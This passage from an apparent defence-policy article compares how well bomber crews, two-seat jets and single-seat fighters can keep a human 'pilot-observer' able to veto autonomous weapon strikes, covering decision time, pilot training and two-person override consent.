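The bomber's great advantage is that it gives the pilot-observer more time. If its sensors first show the bunker ten minutes before release, the pilot-observer has those ten minutes, compared with 35 seconds in the illustrative veto for a CCA. A bomber also does not spend its flight in hard turns. Decisions about evading an air defence radar might still have to be made too fast for a person, but those concern the flying and the mission more than the weapon.

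*Training* would require the Air Force to schedule flights for both pilots to practise by hand, because they would slowly lose their flying skills if software flew most sorties. The former weapon systems officers would bring experience in judging targets, which is harder to acquire.

Either pilot could presumably take the controls, but it is not publicly known whether a cockpit *override* switch can block a weapon regardless of what the software does. A crew of two would at least make a stronger override possible, in which both must consent to an attack. It would also let one sleep while the other watches, as B-2 crews do, so that nobody has to stay alert for an entire flight of a day or more. If both had to consent, the sleeper would have to be woken before an attack, which would be little trouble on a planned strike.

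A single-seat fighter does worse in almost every respect. Its pilot-observer has no colleague to consult and may have only seconds to check a target, possibly while pulling 8G. For close air combat, an air force would do better either to let the pilot fly or to leave the seat empty and have someone farther back approve the target. The B-21, whose crew have time to think, is a much better candidate for a pilot-observer, and so is a two-seat jet that stays behind its drones and directs them.
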